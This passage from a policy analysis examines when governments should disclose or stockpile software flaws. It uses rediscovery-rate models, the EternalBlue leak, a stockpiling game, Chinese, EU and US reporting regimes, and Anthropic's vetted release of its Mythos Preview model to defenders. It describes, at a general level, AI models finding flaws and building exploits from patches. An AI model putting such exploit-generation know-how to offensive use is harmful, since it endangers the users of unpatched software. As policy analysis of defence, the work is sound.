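The well-known 5.7% figure is lower partly because it is a median of yearly results that varied widely. It also counts the whole stockpile, including exploits whose status was uncertain and some that had stopped working when developers rewrote the code. The survival analysis left those out. A board that quotes 5.7% as the chance that a typical working secret will become public within a year is probably underestimating that chance.

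Neither study helps much in identifying which flaws are safe to keep secret. Ablon and Bogart compared types of flaw, operating systems, and open and closed code, and found no characteristic that reliably predicted a long life, though their sample may have been too small to show one. A later RAND study reports that flaws in IT infrastructure have an average life span of about three years, longer than flaws in other kinds of software.

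The one cause for concern in the BUSBY records is bought flaws. Nine of the exploits used flaws from outside sellers, and seven of these became public, after an average of less than a year and a half. Nine cases prove little, but they add to the worry about the VEP's exemption for flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements.

### How long a secret stays worth keeping

Suppose that the chance of somebody else finding a flaw within a year is r. The chance that nobody finds it that year is then 1 − r. If every year carries the same risk, the chance that nobody finds it in t years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself t times. The chance P that somebody has found it by then is:

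P = 1 − (1 − r)^t

Small yearly risks add up. At 5.7% a year, P reaches 25% after five years. At 12.7% it reaches 49%.

Suppose a secret flaw is worth 1 unit a year to an agency, and a hostile finder who also has the flaw would do 10 units of damage a year while it stays open. The agency cannot tell whether such a finder exists, so it must use the expected damage, which is 10 × P units a year, where P is the probability that one does. Once P passes 10%, secrecy is no longer worthwhile because the expected damage exceeds the value of the intelligence.

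| Yearly chance of rediscovery (r) | Where the figure comes from | Time until P reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 1.8 years |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, corrected | 9 months |
| 17.5% | Middle of the withdrawn 15–20% range | 6.6 months |
| 60% | An assumption, for a world of cheap AI searches | 6 weeks |

The VEP reviews retained flaws once a year, which would be often enough at the lowest of these rates but not at the others.

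One of the example's important assumptions is that every finder is hostile. If only one in three were, a rediscovery rate of 12.7% would mean a hostile rediscovery rate of about 4.2%, and the agency could keep the flaw secret for about 2.4 years.

The example also spreads the damage over time. Suppose instead that a hostile finder launches a single attack, which does 10 units of damage in total and makes everybody patch. The agency should then compare the 1 unit of value it gets from the flaw each year with the expected loss for that year, which is 10 × r. At 5.7% the expected loss is 0.57 units, so the agency should keep the flaw for as long as it remains useful. At 12.7% the expected loss is 1.27 units, so it should disclose the flaw today. The two studies would lead to opposite decisions about the same flaw.

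The formula also assumes that time should be counted from the day the agency finds the flaw. But somebody else may have found it earlier, so P may already be above zero on that day.

### Whether AI has raised the rate

Biologists estimate how many frogs live in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked frogs in a second catch. Dan Geer, a security expert, proposed estimating the number of software flaws the same way. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, give an example in which 41 frogs are marked and six of the 62 in the second catch have marks, which implies that the pond holds about 424 frogs.

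The same arithmetic helps explain rediscovery. The second catch took 62 of the pond's 424 frogs, or about 15%, so it also took about 15% of the marked ones. If all flaws were equally easy to find, the yearly chance of losing a secret would be the share of all flaws that other people find that year. AI raises r if it increases the number of flaws found each year by a larger percentage than new code increases the total number of flaws.

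The number of flaws being found has certainly grown. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the best AI systems found 37% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and 86% a year later. The finalists also found 18 real flaws, at an average cost of $152 per task, and the seven finalist systems are now open source, so anyone can use them. Microsoft's monthly security update fixed a record 206 flaws in June 2026 and then 622 in July.

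However, the total number of flaws may be very large. Aggarwal and Singh, who work for the bug bounty company HackerOne, argue that software was always full of flaws and that older methods were too weak to reveal them. They imagine an AI system that finds 800 flaws in its first search and 720 more in an equally thorough second one. Because the second search finds almost as many, the formula they use gives an original total of 8,000. A rival who found 800 of those would have a 10% chance of finding any particular flaw being kept secret.

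This estimate depends on all flaws being equally easy to find, which is unlikely when everybody searches with similar tools. Ablon and Bogart warned in 2017 that even deeply buried flaws could have a high rate of rediscovery if researchers used the same techniques. Two agencies that point the same AI model at the same program would probably find many of the same flaws. Old flaws would be no safer from rediscovery than new ones, as Claude Mythos Preview's discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD suggests. A yearly rediscovery rate of 60% is therefore conceivable for popular software, but no published study has measured it.

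The available data for 2026 are about attacks. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help in the first half of the year. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws published in that period. The article presents this as evidence that attackers are not exploiting AI-found flaws any faster, but the figures show only that attackers are no more likely to exploit them and don't measure speed.

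Across all flaws, the average time between publication in the standard public catalogue and first known use in an attack did fall, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's September report, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, a news story about the report, adds that AI-found flaws are more likely to let an attacker run code on a victim's machine remotely. These findings are compatible with VulnCheck's, because AI may help attackers exploit all flaws sooner, whoever found them. VulnCheck's period also included only a few weeks after companies introduced the most powerful search tools in April and May.

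VulnCheck's 1.3% figure offers little reassurance to an agency keeping a flaw secret. It covers flaws that somebody reported, which the vendor could then fix, and leaves out any that a hostile state found with AI and kept. It is better evidence about the worry that disclosing large numbers of AI-found flaws would give attackers many new weapons. That had not happened by the middle of the year.

The faster attacks weaken the case for disclosure somewhat. An organisation that takes three months to install a patch was safe from the average attack in 2025 but not in 2026. Aggarwal and Singh add that organisations still repair flaws one at a time, so flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. If a vendor has hundreds of reports waiting, it may not patch a newly disclosed flaw for some time.

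### EternalBlue, and whether anyone can keep such a secret

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files over a network. An attacker who could reach that service could take over the machine without a password and without its owner clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years, and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

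After the NSA learned that the Shadow Brokers had EternalBlue among their stolen tools, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published the exploit on 14 April.

On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to copy itself between computers. It scrambled each victim's files and demanded payment to restore them. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, largely stopped it by registering a web address that the program checked before it spread. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

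NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and it spread from there into the networks of multinational companies. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to get their data back. The shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

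A defender of retention can reply that the NSA did tell Microsoft, and that WannaCry's victims had about two months to install the patch. NotPetya also spread by using passwords it collected from infected machines, so it could reach some patched computers.

The NSA's delay still mattered. If it had told Microsoft in 2012, most owners would have had years rather than weeks to install the fix. Microsoft still supported Windows XP then, so people with XP machines would have received the patch through ordinary updates. By 2017 that support had ended, and Microsoft released a free XP patch to the public only after the WannaCry attack.

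The secret was stolen, so even a perfect estimate of r would not have warned the NSA. The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Using a tool can also reveal it to others. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group that others have linked to China, had used a version of one of the NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. Symantec's leading theory was that Buckeye had observed an attack and built a copy from the network traffic.

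People in the exploit business did not expect this. None of the exploit developers and researchers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart thought they had lost an exploit through a leak or because a customer had used it. The study came out in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

The formula can include theft by adding s, the yearly chance of a leak. The chance that a secret survives a year is then (1 − r) × (1 − s). With r at 5.7% and s at 5%, the agency in the worked example should disclose after about 11 months instead of 1.8 years. Nobody knows the real value of s, and an average would understate the problem. At the RAND rate, an agency with 50 flaws would lose about three a year to rediscovery, one at a time, but a leak can expose all 50 at once, when vendors have no patches ready.

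### Whose harm, and whose gain

The intelligence gained from a flaw is hard to value in dollars, but the price of a substitute limits how much keeping the flaw is worth. If an agency could buy equally good access for $1 million, keeping the flaw saves it at most $1 million. According to Ablon and Bogart, the FBI reportedly paid about that much for the method that opened the San Bernardino iPhone.

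The harm from a flaw like EternalBlue can be thousands of times greater. A 1-in-10,000 chance of another NotPetya carries an expected cost of $1 million. By that standard, if a flaw lets an attack spread by itself through software that everyone uses, an agency should almost never keep it secret unless it has no substitute and the intelligence is exceptionally valuable. The agency could easily justify keeping secret a flaw in a radio that only one hostile army uses. Most flaws fall between these extremes, and the decision depends on guesses about rediscovery and theft.

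The comparison also obscures the fact that some people benefit while others are harmed. The NSA got the intelligence from EternalBlue, while English patients and a Danish shipping company were harmed after it leaked. An agency that counts only the harm to itself will keep flaws secret that it would disclose if it had to compensate every victim. The VEP's board is supposed to correct for this by giving other departments a vote, but no department represents people abroad who are harmed when the US keeps a flaw secret.

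### A model in which both states stockpile

In 2010, Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, in *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us*, used game theory to model how two rival states would act if each pursued its own interests. Both states run the same software. A state that finds a flaw can tell the vendor, which makes both states safe and gives each a score of 0, or it can stockpile the flaw. If it stockpiles, the rival may later find the same flaw and face the same choice. A state that finds a flaw does not know whether its rival already has it.

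If only one state holds a flaw, it gains 1 and its exposed rival loses 1. If both hold it, these effects cancel out. In either case, each state also loses δ, between 0 and 1, for the harm that criminals and others do to its public while the flaw stays open.

Suppose that the states are equally skilled, so that each has a 50% chance of finding a flaw first and a 50% chance of rediscovering one that the other has stockpiled. Let δ be 0.2. A state that stockpiles against a rival that discloses will be the sole holder a quarter of the time, and will then score 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. Its average score is therefore 0.2. The other scores follow in the same way, with the first state's score given first:

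| | Rival discloses | Rival stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| **State discloses** | 0, 0 | −0.3, 0.2 |
| **State stockpiles** | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each state scores higher by stockpiling, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stockpile and score −0.2 each, although each would have scored 0 if both had disclosed.

Greater harm to the public only partly changes the result. When two states are equally matched and one stockpiles, the other does better by disclosing once δ passes one third. The threshold is lower for a weaker state. A state with only a 20% chance of finding a flaw first should disclose once δ passes 0.11, while its stronger rival goes on stockpiling. Moore and colleagues found that mutual disclosure is stable only when δ equals 1, meaning that the harm to a state's own public cancels its whole advantage.

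In this greatly simplified model, vendors fix flaws instantly and every flaw is equally useful as a weapon. In reality, many flaws are of little use to spies, which may help explain why the US government discloses dozens a year. The states in the model also interact only once per flaw, so neither can reward the other for disclosing.

More surprisingly, the model assumes that equally skilled states have a 50% chance of finding each other's secrets, far higher than the rates in either of the 2017 studies. If their chance of rediscovering a stockpiled flaw is instead q, one of them should disclose it once the public harm reaches (1 − q) / (1 + q). With q at 12.7%, this threshold is 0.77, so rare rediscovery makes stockpiling even more tempting than Moore and colleagues calculated. If AI raised q to 60%, the threshold would fall to 0.25. Even then, only one of the two states would disclose, and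 each would be better off if the other did.

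## Rules under which the state is told first

Besides looking for flaws itself, a state can require companies to report them or ask for early use of the AI models that find them. Either way, officials may learn of a flaw before anyone has a fix, and some of them may work alongside people whose job is to hack foreign computers. Whoever hears first can help fix the flaw, but can also exploit it or delay the warning.

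### China's two-day rule

In July 2021, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other authorities issued regulations on flaws in network products, which took effect that September. A company that supplies such a product in China must report a flaw to the ministry within two days of learning about it, even if no fix exists. The report must cover the affected versions, the technical nature of the flaw and the likely harm. React's developers worked fast, but their patch still came out four days after Davidson's report. Under the Chinese rule, the ministry would have had the details a day or two before the public had the patch.

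The regulations also apply to the people who find flaws. A researcher in China may tell the vendor about an unpublished flaw, even if the vendor is foreign, but may not give details to anyone else abroad, including coordinators such as CERT/CC.

In an early case, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation in November 2021 about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a very widely used logging library. Telling the maintainer first is ordinary coordinated disclosure. In December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

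There is fairly good evidence that Chinese intelligence services receive these reports. Under the regulations, the ministry passes them to a police-run centre and to CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response team. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council think tank, traced where they go next. It found that CNCERT/CC's partners included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a security company with past links to military hacking.

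It is harder to show that the services then use the flaws. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hackers based in China were using more zero-days, and judged that this probably reflected the first full year of the new rule. But the main evidence for that link is the timing, and the Ministry of State Security also gets flaws through a separate, voluntary scheme. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 companies in that scheme, which together provide at least 1,955 flaws a year. No public study has traced a particular flaw from a vendor's compulsory report to a state attack.

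There is older evidence of delay in one of China's public databases of flaws, which the Ministry of State Security runs. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that flaws usually appeared in the database quickly, but some of the most dangerous appeared late, including one that Chinese hackers were using at the time. When the company checked again in 2018, somebody had changed the original publication dates of 267 of the 268 late entries it had identified. The changes look like an attempt to hide the delays, though they don't prove that every delay served an operation.

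The rule has also made it harder for Chinese defenders to get help. Microsoft gives some security companies early notice of its patches so that they can prepare protections. In August 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software that it blamed partly on Chinese state hackers, Microsoft stopped sending sample exploit code to those in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government.

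### Europe's duty to report flaws already in use

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, has required manufacturers to report certain flaws since 11 September 2026. It covers far fewer flaws than the Chinese rule. A manufacturer has to report a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. A flaw that a researcher finds through good-faith testing does not trigger the reporting duty. When the duty applies, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround.

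An agency would find it hard to defend keeping a flaw secret when at least one attacker already has it, because the chance of rediscovery is then 100%. A spy agency might still want to use the flaw until the patch arrives, but it could not claim that secrecy protected anyone.

The manufacturer reports through a shared platform to a national computer security incident response team, usually the one in the manufacturer's home country, and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then informs its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. It may delay doing so on security grounds for as long as strictly necessary, for example while a researcher and vendor are still coordinating. In exceptional cases, the manufacturer can ask that even ENISA receive only an outline until the danger has passed. The early notices describe the flaw in general terms, and the Act does not require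 manufacturers to hand over a working exploit.

In October 2023 more than 50 security experts and organisations signed an open letter against the draft. They warned that dozens of government bodies would hold a running list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence agencies could exploit and thieves could steal. They also feared that hurried reports would disrupt cooperation between vendors and the people who find flaws. They asked lawmakers to forbid the use of reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and to start the reporting deadline only once a patch was public. The final Act lets national teams hold reports back but includes neither change.

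The missing ban matters more in some countries than in others. France's response team belongs to ANSSI, a defensive agency outside the intelligence services, while one of Spain's belongs to the national intelligence centre. The duty is only three months old, and no evidence of misuse has emerged.

### The American order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It invites companies to share their AI models and the flaws those models find, but doesn't require them to report anything.

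The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The test is classified. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The order expressly rules out reading this part as a licensing requirement.

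The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. Developers may feel less free to decline than the order suggests. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that in June the administration forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries, then relaxed the restriction weeks later.

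The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for flaws, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, and the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA support it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the administration had not named an agency to handle the daily work or explained how it would protect sensitive data.

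### How a report passes through Gold Eagle

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to check a free code library, and the model reports 40 possible flaws. Gold Eagle's organisers first want to know whether anyone else is scanning the same library, so that two teams don't pay for the same search. The bank can then submit its findings through VINCE, a flaw-reporting platform built by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC.

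Software sorts the reports, checks whether the flaws are real and merges duplicates. If 25 of the bank's 40 findings are false alarms and another 10 match earlier reports, five new flaws remain. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), reports that meet CISA's conditions for coordinated disclosure then open a case in VINCE, where the coordinators contact the vendor. A White House official told reporters that engineers from government and industry would decide which flaws to fix first and help fix them.

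As its last step, Gold Eagle is supposed to send patches and advice to vendors, agencies and the operators of essential services. At the launch, according to The Record, the administrators were still creating a way to get information about flaws to the people who needed it without leaks.

CISA has already changed how it receives vulnerability reports. A notice above the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* announced that CISA would launch a new platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September, and that all reports meant for CISA would have to go through it after 17 November. CISA manages its cases directly on the platform. The notice does not mention Gold Eagle.

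Almost nothing about the results is public. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in flaws but gave no figures, and no count of reports received, flaws confirmed or patches issued seems to have been published since. The list of participants is also mostly secret, but WaterISAC, the American water industry's body for sharing security information, told its members in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it was taking part. Katie Moussouris told the news site Cybersecurity Dive in August that the government should record a baseline straight away, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

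### Whether a hacking agency sees the flaw before the fix

China's rules probably let its intelligence services learn of vulnerabilities before they are patched. The reporting deadline usually falls before a patch is ready, and Cary and Del Rosso traced a path from the reports to the Ministry of State Security. In Europe, whether intelligence services learn of vulnerabilities that early depends on which national team receives the report and what that team tells its government.

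In the United States, no published text grants or denies NSA staff access to individual reports. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which helps run Gold Eagle, and the order gave the NSA a say in Gold Eagle's design. CERT/CC's ordinary rules would do little to prevent such access, because CERT/CC may tell its sponsors about a flaw before the public, and CISA is a sponsor.

The 30 days of early access are a clearer case, since the NSA could run a new model on any software it likes before hospitals or banks can use the same model to defend themselves. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos even before the order. A developer can grant this access without postponing its release, so the month need not delay other defenders. But during that month, almost nobody else has the tool to find the flaws that the NSA finds.

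The VEP ought to govern whether the NSA can keep such a flaw, since the government would have discovered it itself. But the board normally meets only once a month, so the whole 30 days could pass before a vote.

The order also allows for "nondisclosure requirements" when a developer shares a model, which could trigger paragraph 5.4 of the VEP charter, the vague clause on such agreements. If an agreement covers only the model's design, flaws the model finds should go to the board as usual. If it also covers the model's output, an agency could argue that the board has no power to disclose those flaws. No outsider knows which wording the agreements use.

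### What would stop misuse or delay

No public text applies the VEP to flaws that companies report through Gold Eagle. Neither the order nor the White House's launch statement mentions the process. Under the U.S. government's VEP charter, a flaw that a company reports to Gold Eagle before telling the vendor would seem to qualify for review, but one that the vendor already knows about would not. The charter also has an exception that, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation, covers flaws that researchers report to bodies like US-CERT for immediate response. CISA has since absorbed US-CERT, so Gold Eagle's reports may well fall under the exception.

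Leaving a report out of the VEP protects the person who sent it only if something else forbids offensive use. CISA took that extra step in 2020 for a different set of reports, those from outsiders who find flaws in federal agencies' own systems. Its directive, which HackerOne summarises in *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, bars agencies from submitting those reports to the VEP "or any similar process". Security Magazine lists the accompanying principle as "Defense, not offense". The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, likewise promises in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to use reports for defensive purposes only. The government has not published the same promise for Gold Eagle, although it could do so in one sentence.

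The best existing protection is probably the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from lawsuits to encourage them to share information about threats. Federal agencies may use what companies share only for listed purposes, chiefly protecting computer systems, but also preventing serious harm, such as a terrorist attack, and prosecuting certain crimes. Ordinary foreign spying is not on the list. However, the law also requires the government to pass the information to several departments, including the Pentagon.

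It is uncertain whether the law covers Gold Eagle. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley advises companies to check whether their participation qualifies. Wiley also warned that the law would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A senior White House official had told reporters in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

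CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after receiving it, even if the vendor has no patch, which limits how long anyone can benefit from withholding it. Jamison reports that CISA's coordinated disclosure programme will keep its established standards, so a report that opens a case should have some protection of this kind. The gap is the period before a case opens. In *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown lists among the open questions how long findings will stay inside the programme, whether all of them will be released in the same way, and whether a participating software company may warn its own customers.

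Delay could also come from a lack of staff. Moussouris says CERT/CC does not have the money for enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that submissions could wait weeks or months. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse for 2027. CISA is also losing Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee its work on software flaws and planned to start a new job in November, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*. If a report sits unread for two months, outsiders cannot tell whether there were too few analysts or an agency wanted the delay.

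### What a central office could do better

The argument for a central clearinghouse starts with the number of flaws. Anthropic and the partners using its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first month, according to FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026). If five companies point similar models at the same library, its volunteer maintainer may get five reports of one flaw, along with many false reports. A clearinghouse could send one checked report instead. Moussouris, who has many doubts about Gold Eagle, thinks this would have "real value if it is executed well".

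Each duplicate report is a case of rediscovery, so counting duplicates could also settle how often rediscovery happens, the question that divided Ablon and Bogart from Herr and colleagues. If the Treasury published the share of reports that matched an earlier one, and the time between them, the VEP's board would have its first real evidence of how quickly AI users find the same flaws. The figure would still not count people who find a flaw and tell nobody.

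The government can also help set priorities, because it knows which flaws foreign spies and criminal gangs are likely to want. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that government has an important job in informing people about a flaw and what to do about it. Small towns and utilities would gain the most. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, argues in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that shared findings would "level the playing field" for operators who can't search for flaws themselves.

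These benefits depend on companies taking part, and most finders will still go straight to the vendor. Moussouris expects Gold Eagle to be better at coordinating the government's own scanning than anyone else's. The industry has also set up its own coordination projects, including one at the Linux Foundation and another at Chainguard. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security company Corridor, sees no need for the government to step in and would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already assigned to warn people about flaws.

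Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO that companies may hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix, because it isn't clear what legal protection they would get. A public ban on the offensive use of reported flaws would not clarify that protection, but it would remove another reason to hesitate.

Even a well-run clearinghouse does not install patches. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes several practitioners who think Gold Eagle may be working on the wrong bottleneck. One of them, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, points to CISA's list of more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to have used. Federal agencies are missing binding deadlines for fixing them. Better priorities would help an agency that can fix 50 flaws a month choose the right 50, but the rest would still wait.

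### A single target for thieves

A store of unpatched flaws is worth stealing, as the NSA learned when the Shadow Brokers leaked its hacking tools. Moussouris calls Gold Eagle's collection a "juicy target" because an attacker could get flaws in more than a thousand projects from one database instead of hacking each project.

This has happened to smaller collections. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had used a stolen password to read private reports in its bug tracker, including 53 on severe flaws in Firefox. Mozilla had fixed 43 of these flaws before the intruder read about them, but not the other ten. It believed the intruder had used one flaw from the tracker to attack Firefox users.

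The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, and in November its financial crimes bureau took systems offline after a hack, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*. No public information connects that attack to Gold Eagle.

FDD recommends strict access controls and constant monitoring, which would reduce the chance of a theft. Faster repairs would reduce the damage from a theft, because the database would hold fewer unpatched flaws. If 1,000 serious flaws arrive each month and vendors take three months to fix each one, the database holds about 3,000 unpatched flaws at any time. If vendors took one month, it would hold about 1,000.

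The other way to limit the damage is to store less about each flaw, as the EU does by asking for only a general description at first. Gold Eagle can't easily copy this, because its staff need the technical details to tell whether a flaw is real and whether two reports describe the same one.

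## Giving a defensive AI model to chosen defenders

A clearinghouse gathers flaws so that somebody can fix them. An AI company can instead give organisations a model to search their own software for flaws. Because the model can also write exploits, the company may give it to vetted defenders first and to everyone else later, if at all. This is called differential access. The vetting only has to keep the model from attackers until they get a comparable one elsewhere. By then, the defenders should have fixed most of the flaws such a model would find.

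### What a head start has to achieve

The British government's AI Security Institute calls this period "preparation time" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker with such a model would eventually find 1,000 serious flaws. The chosen organisations look after the software that contains 70% of them, the model finds 80% of the flaws in that software, and users install fixes for half of those in time. The head start then removes 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 280 flaws, and the attacker still finds the other 720.

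A model that found every flaw in the software it searched would raise the number of flaws removed from 280 to 350. If users instead installed every fix in time, the number would rise to 560. A better model improves only one of the three percentages, the share of flaws found, which was already the highest. The policy's success therefore depends on whether defenders can patch in time, whether the company chose the right defenders, and how far behind its rivals are.

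A head start can also leave some people worse off, because attackers can learn from each patch where a flaw was. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. If a chosen vendor issues hundreds of extra patches, customers who install them slowly are exposed to hundreds of flaws that attackers can now study.

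### Who got Mythos Preview, and on what terms

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its access programme on 7 April 2026. The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) were Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own code and the open-source code they relied on.

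Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and volunteer maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme. Partners agreed to share what they learned "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

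The company wanted to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and to test them on a less capable model, before releasing any model of this class more widely.

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. The new group filled gaps in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

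In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger, three-tier scheme that any security team can apply to join. The latest model in the series, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is still available only to vetted organisations but costs less than a third of the original price.

### How many flaws the defenders fixed

Partners that could repair their own code did best. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and classed 400 of them as serious. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports these figures but gives no number of fixes for Cloudflare or for the partners as a group.

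Microsoft's internal figures show how a large vendor could fall behind on patching. ProPublica obtained slides and viewed a recording of a company meeting in mid-May. About 50 full-time employees had access to Mythos. In April alone, Microsoft had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, its program for managing and sharing documents. It had also found hundreds of critical and important bugs in products such as Microsoft 365 and Teams, and had not yet patched most of them.

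Hans Andersen, an engineering manager, told staff that they had roughly two weeks left until 31 May, which he said was "considered the day when the rest of the world will have caught up". But the SharePoint team planned to start on the important bugs in August, and on about 300 "moderate" ones after that. Microsoft declined to tell ProPublica how many bugs it had fixed since the meeting.

Leaving moderate bugs until last is normal, but it is riskier when attackers have a model like Mythos, which can combine several small flaws into one serious attack. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that Microsoft's approach "may be underpricing risks". Microsoft replied that it takes such combinations into account.

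Open-source projects depended on Anthropic to tell them what it had found. The company scanned their code itself and added each suspected flaw to a list. One of six outside security firms then reproduced the flaw, judged how serious it was and wrote a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sent some findings directly, without this check, including to maintainers who had asked for them.

Anthropic (2026) tracks this work on a public dashboard, which listed 37,966 suspected flaws by 2 November. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Progress can be measured against an earlier count, which Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

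| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

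The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced, and the direct reports include false alarms and minor bugs. But in May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had reported, although many of those reports were recent. Anthropic said serious bugs took two weeks to repair on average, but that presumably covers only bugs that had been repaired. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

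Anthropic has also confirmed many flaws that it has not reported. Of the 6,009 findings that the outside firms confirmed, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through that route by November. Some of the rest turned out to be known already, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real and blames a shortage of reviewers. It gains nothing from this secrecy, so the withholding is not strategic, but it leaves users just as exposed as strategic withholding would.

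Outsiders have had trouble checking these numbers. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details. "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*.

More evidence was available by September. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for VulnCheck, found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 421 on the dashboard. Claude had rated 91.5% of one group of findings high or critical, but the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that severely. In 18 cases the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it, so the delay had let somebody else find it first.

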